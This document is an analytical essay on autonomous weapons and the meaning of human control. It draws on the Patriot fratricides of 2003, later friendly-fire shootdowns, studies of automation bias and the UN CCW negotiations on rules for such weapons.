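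Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The number of Patriot batteries is less certain, since the Defense Science Board gives both 60 and up to 62, and the figures in a December 2004 U.S. Army statement total 54. Whatever the number, the main problem was that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, a system that mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile would have produced about as many false alarms as correct ones.

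Hawley calls the shootdowns normal accidents. But he also says he had warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. A member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". The Defense Science Board noted that the IFF had performed poorly in many exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.

Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the Army could have known what was wrong, because exercises had found one of the most important faults in the Tornado case. The case is therefore weak evidence that testing cannot find such faults, and better evidence that militaries go to war with faults they know about. *Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of its four cases, argues that the two dominant theories of accidents overlook flaws in how militaries buy and develop software.

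The Hornet shootdown fits Perrow's theory better. The standby rule was meant to prevent another shootdown, but it created a new way to fail by giving the word "ready" a consequence that the officer did not know about or had forgotten.

### A Patriot that nobody could stop

Scharre asks what would have happened if the Patriots had been fully autonomous, with nobody able to watch or stop them. He thinks the events behind the Hornet's loss were too unusual to recur, but that a Patriot could easily have mistaken another aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. A Patriot had locked on to the F-16 only a day after the Tornado was lost, and Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. He concludes that there could have been "far more fratricides".

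This is plausible. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they launched nothing more during the invasion. But an earlier attempt to fix the problem had not prevented that shootdown, which came ten days after the first. The counterfactual also leaves out the crew on the ground who could switch off a real Patriot, so it is more realistic for a drone hundreds of miles away.

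People supervised the systems in both shootdowns, so the incidents show that such failures happen but not how often a fully autonomous weapon would fail. The rate could be higher because nobody would be there to reject a bad target, or lower, since a human order set off the launch against the Hornet.

### Later friendly fire

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One aircraft was lost after its crew ejected, and the other missile passed a plane's length or two behind its target. The ship had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels then attacking the carrier's group.

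Automation played a large part, though a person decided to fire. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF and data link had been failing for weeks, and that sailors on watch did not know the IFF was down. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the ships' combat system. Investigators still found that the captain's decision was wrong given the information he had. The public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to poor joint training, backup and cohesion, and does not mention software.

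As with the Tornado, IFF failed and people believed a false track, this time 21 years after the Defense Science Board began studying the problem. The case also shows how long it can take to correct a failure. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship fired both missiles within about a minute, but the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. An automatic system firing at the same rate could have launched several more in that time.

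In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation. It is unclear whether an official finding followed. The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter shot them down, though TWZ could not confirm this at the time. If the report is right, automation may have had little to do with the incident, and the crew of one aircraft made the same mistake three times. That would count against Scharre's view that a human in the loop can correct course after the first wrong shot.

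On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot ejected safely. According to Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, the military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting", the Pentagon's current term for "friendly fire". The investigation is still open, so nobody outside it can yet say what part automation played.

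### What an enemy adds

A weapon has an enemy who wants it to fail, unlike a nuclear plant, where everyone who works there wants it to run safely. The enemy may break into the weapon's software, feed it false signals, or learn how it behaves and exploit that. Testers can't simply estimate how often such a failure would occur by chance, because the enemy will look for the conditions that cause it and create them.

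Two opposing systems can also interact in ways that neither side planned, because neither will share its software with the other. Scharre's example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 10% within minutes. US regulators concluded that an automated program had triggered it by making a very large sale in 20 minutes instead of several hours. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, driving prices down.

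Other researchers dispute that account. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with using his own algorithms to manipulate the market, and a senior regulator said the trader had helped create the conditions for the crash. Scharre therefore claims only that automated trading made the crash worse.

Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price moves too fast. They halted trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Two opposing armies have no such regulator, and Scharre feared that their autonomous weapons might react to each other so quickly that a small clash became a "flash war" before leaders understood what was happening.

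The flash crash analogy makes the danger easy to understand but is little help in estimating its likelihood. Trading programs were already allowed to buy and sell without human approval. A flash war would require forces on both sides that are allowed to attack without human approval and are close enough to set each other off. Governments can refuse to allow this. Limits on ammunition and range would also slow an exchange of fire, and electronic trading has no close equivalent to those limits. But a government cannot undo a missile strike, whereas most share prices recovered on the afternoon of the crash.

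### Can normal accident theory be wrong?

Critics object that Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because an accident confirms it while a long period without one may only mean that not enough time has passed. Scharre writes that failures are inevitable "over a long enough time horizon", but this is true of any event whose yearly probability stays above some fixed level, however small. A failure with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening within a century. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, the chance within a century is 0.1%. Both failures are inevitable eventually, but a military might reasonably accept the second risk.

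Near misses can support either side of the argument. In 1980 a faulty computer chip led American commanders to report 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles to the president's national security adviser before they realised that the alarm was false. Scharre takes such cases as a sign that militaries manage even their most dangerous weapons poorly. A critic can answer that the safeguards worked, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon by accident.

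The theory is easier to test as a claim that complex, tightly coupled systems will have more serious accidents than simpler, more loosely coupled ones, even when equally careful people run them. It is difficult to measure complexity and coupling before an accident, but measuring them afterward risks judging a system complex because it failed.

A rival school of research studies "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. Scharre's example is the US Navy's submarine force. From 1915 to 1963 it lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. The last was the USS *Thresher*, after which the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. At the old rate the Navy would have lost about 13 more by 2003, but it lost only one, the USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not certified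 under SUBSAFE. The drop is too large to dismiss, although submarines changed in other ways over those decades and the programme may not explain all of it.

Scharre replies that the American submarine force is unusual. Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents, and he thinks it "effectively impossible" to hold every autonomous weapon in every military to SUBSAFE's standard. This is a good argument against expecting all countries to be careful, but a weaker one against a single military that wants to field one type of weapon under strict rules. It also implies that organisation can greatly change the accident rate. However, SUBSAFE has an easier task than weapon testing, because an enemy can adapt to get past safety checks and water pressure cannot.

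In Hawley's judgement, the Patriot force had not become such an organisation by 2017. The Army had added oversight of firing decisions and begun teaching crews to question the system, but it had not made their training much longer and still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

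## What human control requires and whether it works

The Patriot crews of 2003 had the authority to hold their fire, but they trusted the machine too much to use that authority well. Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted a standard, which they called "meaningful human control", that would distinguish real control from nominal control.

Article 36, a British group that works on weapons policy and law, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. A defence minister had just promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". But the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine paper that it would be "only a small technical step" for an unmanned aircraft to fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this could be legal. Article 36 objected in *Killer Robots* (2013) that someone sets the limits of even a fully autonomous weapon's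 mission, so a promise of "human control" rules out very little. For every individual attack, the group wanted operators to have adequate information, to start the attack with a positive action and to be accountable for the outcome, though one attack could include several targets.

### How the primer defines control

In their March 2015 primer, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre warned that the phrase could become "an empty platitude" if nobody defined it. They found that some people treat meaningful human control as a principle of design and use that helps soldiers obey the existing laws of war. Others see it as a separate legal requirement, so a weapon that met every existing rule could still be illegal. They declined to choose between these readings but leaned towards the first when they wrote that human control should focus on helping weapons comply with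 international law.

Horowitz and Scharre find three concerns in the debate that might justify a further requirement even for weapons that can obey the law. The first is accountability. If an autonomous weapon fails and hits the wrong target, perhaps nobody will answer for it, because the operator did not choose that target. The second is moral responsibility. Weighing civilian deaths against military gain is a moral judgement, and some people think humans should make it even if a machine could do so lawfully. The third is controllability, since a military under pressure might build a weapon that is lawful when it works but does great harm when it fails.

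The project uses an example from the philosopher Peter Asaro to show that meaningful control requires more than human action. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. That person fires every shot but knows nothing about the target or the consequences.

Horowitz and Scharre then look at how people use weapons today. A soldier entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. A pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. Another pilot may bomb a building that lawyers and commanders chose days earlier, in which case the people who chose it are responsible for that choice. From these cases they draw three components of meaningful human control:

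1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

The first two components address accountability and moral responsibility, because a person who knowingly decides to use force can answer for it. The third addresses controllability and draws on Directive 3000.09, which calls for realistic tests, clear displays, time limits and protection against tampering.

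### The catapult argument

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that campaigns for limits on military robots, had proposed a stricter standard in May 2014.

| Standard | What the human must know | What the human must do | Stopping an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | "Adequate" information about the target area, the reason for choosing the target, the mission and the weapon's effects | Start each attack by a positive action | No stated requirement |
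| ICRAC | Everything about the target area, including changes since the attack was planned | Take an active mental part, with enough time to deliberate | There must be a quick way to suspend or abort the attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough to judge whether the action is lawful | Make an informed, conscious decision | No requirement, but testing and training must ensure effective control |

Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area "since at least the invention of the catapult". A catapult stone also cannot be recalled once launched. If humans have almost never had "meaningful" control in war, they argue, the standard cannot be used to explain what is new about autonomous weapons. They also doubt that states would adopt a definition that outlaws weapons they use without controversy.

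This argument works better against requiring perfect knowledge than against requiring a way to stop the weapon. A catapult stone is in the air for seconds and cannot pick a new target, whereas a Harpy may search for more than two hours. The law has also limited how long a weapon may stay dangerous after people lose control of it. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) cites a 1907 treaty that required unanchored sea mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control. A similar time limit could allow catapults and homing missiles while restricting weapons that search for hours.

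Current practice need not set the standard, because states sometimes decide that an old practice was wrong. Armies had used anti-personnel mines for decades before the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outlawed those that a victim sets off. As Human Rights Watch notes, the treaty still allows mines that a soldier detonates by remote control.

The primer's method is also circular. Horowitz and Scharre assume that humans meaningfully control the weapons now in use, then define such control by what these cases have in common. Such a definition cannot show that an existing weapon lacks human control. They list supervised air defences as examples of control, yet in a footnote they cite the Patriot shootdowns as a real case of the accountability gap. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), Horowitz wrote that nobody was personally accountable in the end for a Patriot shootdown in 2003, although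 an Army board had recommended a reprimand over the loss of the Hornet.

Article 36 drew the opposite lesson from existing weapons such as ship defences and sensor fuzed weapons. It accepted that their operators exercise some control by understanding the sensors and limiting where and for how long they work, but warned that without a definition of meaningful control, these weapons could start a "slippery slope" towards greater autonomy.

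The most important difference is that the three components do not require a human to choose each target. A trained crew could launch a well-tested Harpy into an area that the crew knows has no civilians. The crew would be making an informed decision and could judge the attack lawful, even though nobody had chosen a particular radar. Horowitz comes close to accepting this in his 2016 essay. He concedes that a Harpy will destroy a radar even if it is on top of a school, but he sees little ethical difference between autonomous and ordinary munitions when the person launching them has enough information. He worries more about autonomous drones that patrol for insurgents and software that plans whole operations, because their behaviour would be harder to predict.

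### Control at what level?

Horowitz and Scharre leave open the level of command at which someone must have control. When a squad storms a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has approved the mission and each soldier decides when to fire. Engineers also exercise a kind of control when they design the weapon.

Whether a weapon is under meaningful human control can depend on the level at which control is required. If approving the rules of engagement is enough, a general could meaningfully control a thousand drones without knowing about any of their attacks. But if control must cover each attack, someone has to consider each target and its surroundings. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* noted in 2014 that Article 36 meant control over individual attacks, but that others were using "meaningful human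 control" without this condition. Horowitz and Scharre ask whether control over individual attacks is necessary and how the answer would affect their three concerns, but they do not answer, so their definition leaves the main dispute with the campaigners unsettled.

### Operator, moral agent and fail-safe

In his 2016 report on effective control, Scharre distinguishes three roles a person may have in an attack. An essential operator performs a task the weapon needs in order to work. A moral agent judges whether the attack is right, for instance whether the target is worth the likely harm to civilians. A fail-safe steps in when the weapon fails or the situation changes.

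An incident from the Kosovo war shows all three. On 17 April 1999 two American F-15E aircraft set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched an AGM-130, which a weapons officer steers using an infrared camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church but no identifiable radar.

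The officer was an essential operator because the weapon needed steering. A satellite-guided bomb would not need steering, but a person could still judge the attack and call it off if the bomb had a data link and someone could see the target. Automating one human role therefore does not necessarily remove the others.

The case also weakens the primer's argument against ICRAC. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that requirements to abort or redirect a weapon after launch "lack feasibility and precedent in warfare", though they had earlier granted that some modern weapons allow it. An officer had done so sixteen years before. But a data link that allows this has drawbacks. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, describes an American weapon called LOCAAS that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. The Pentagon developed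 and tested it but never fielded it, because officials thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high. Work, a former deputy defence secretary, writes that a data link could have solved the problem but would have added cost and new weaknesses.

Scharre's preferred model is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its radars track the incoming rounds, and its software marks off zones around friendly aircraft where the gun may not fire. A human checks that the target is real and that no friendly aircraft are in the way before authorising each engagement. In Scharre's view, the human keeps one mistake from leading straight to the next, like a circuit breaker on a stock exchange.

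But C-RAM also comes close to the light-bulb example. Scharre quotes an operator who says that the human "just presses the button" to authorise the weapon. This is real control only if the operator has information that the computer might have missed and enough time to use it. Scharre accepts that without suitable training and a habit of questioning the machine, the human would be in the loop "in name only".

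Scharre gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a missile warning centre on 26 September 1983. The computer indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more, and he reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the satellites to give a false alarm. Scharre says an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do".

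Petrov's case shows that a person can catch an error nobody planned for, but not how often people do. Scharre admits that nobody knows how Petrov's superiors would have reacted to a report of an attack. As an example of human error, Work cites the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, because its commanders were overwhelmed by simultaneous threats. Work thinks better automation might have prevented this. He also cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan, according to which mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces and humans made most of those mistakes.

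### The chess analogy

Scharre wants "centaur" teams, in which automation provides speed and precision while people remain moral agents and fail-safes. He therefore calls the choice between humans and machines a false one. The name comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997 and a year later introduced a form of the game in which humans play with computer help. Scharre wrote in 2016 that such teams played better than either humans or computers alone.

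Scharre takes back much of this in a footnote. He writes that when chess players have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human adds nothing and may introduce errors. He expected that time limit to rise as computers improved, until humans added nothing however long they had. He compares fast chess to defending against a mass of incoming missiles.

His forecast has largely come true. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing even in slow games. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move and use any program they like, nearly all games end in draws.

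The chess analogy therefore no longer supports human-machine teams, but that does not prove that armies should drop them. In chess, unlike in war, the rules never change and both players see the whole board. Petrov was useful because he knew something about war that nobody had put into the computer.

### What experiments show

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than humans alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision, as an operator approving targets does.

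Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. People overruled the AI too often when it was right. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. If targeting software becomes more accurate than its operators, adding a human may therefore increase ordinary mistakes.

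That counts against Scharre's claim that the best systems will combine humans and machines, but less against his case for a fail-safe. The experiments measured average accuracy, while a fail-safe is meant to stop a rare run of errors. Even a poor check can make a large failure much less likely. Suppose faulty software proposes ten wrong targets in a row, and the operator has a 10% chance of rejecting each one, independently of the others. The chance that the operator approves all ten is 35%. With a 50% chance of rejecting each target, it falls to 0.1%.

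However, judgements in war are often not independent. An operator who believes a false display once will probably believe it again. At Nasiriyah, the American pilots kept attacking on the same false report. Automation bias, meaning uncritical trust in what a machine reports or recommends, makes repeated errors like these more likely.

Horowitz later studied that bias with Lauren Kahn. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a little familiarity with AI may not be enough to make someone a good supervisor. But the participants were members of the public, and the experiment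 compared people with different backgrounds instead of training them.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, found a stronger effect. Participants in a simulated drone mission decided whether briefly shown targets were enemies or civilians, then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they usually changed their minds. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing. The participants were not trained soldiers and the images were hard to judge, so the figures do not carry over to a real crew. The study still shows how easily a person with full authority to refuse can stop being an independent check.

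The war with Iran that began in February 2026 raised the same worry about software that helps people choose targets. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) described press reports that cited US officials and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The company says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Until it does, it is unclear whether automation bias was a cause of the strike.

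### From the primer to the UN talks

By the time CNAS published the primer, diplomats were already discussing human control. Human Rights Watch counted at least nine states that raised it at the CCW meeting in 2014 and at least 27 in 2015. The United States and Israel preferred the phrase "appropriate human judgment". Israel argued that the people who design, test and deploy a weapon already exercise it. Human Rights Watch thought the two phrases served much the same purpose, but that "control" was more likely to include the power to reverse a machine's decision.

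CNAS took its case directly to diplomats with a guide for delegates in April 2015 and, a year later, Scharre and Sayler's *Autonomous Weapons and Human Control*. In his *Remarks* to the UN expert group in November 2017, Scharre said the exact term mattered less than the reasons for involving humans. He asked which decisions people would still want to make in war if they had every technology they could imagine. That question makes most sense if human control has value beyond helping weapons obey the law, so it brings him closer to the reading that he and Horowitz had called "maximalist".

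The clearest reference to the primer outside CNAS is in a December 2016 Human Rights Watch report. The report argued against critics who think that control during design and deployment is enough, and cited the primer as one source for their view. But the cited page only describes the three concerns, and Horowitz and Scharre had expressly left open the question of level. For its own definition of meaningful control, Human Rights Watch cited *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), by Richard Moyes of Article 36.

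According to Work, the CCW states agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. This principle is compatible with the primer's three components and does not clearly require a human to choose each target. The similarity alone does not show that the primer influenced the text.

The talks reached their next decision on 21 November 2026, at the end of a five-day review conference in Geneva. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The states pledged only to develop rules within two years. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving its content and legal status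 open.

Horowitz and Scharre had warned that states were unlikely to adopt a definition of human control that ruled out weapons they already used. Because decisions require consensus, any one state can block such a definition.
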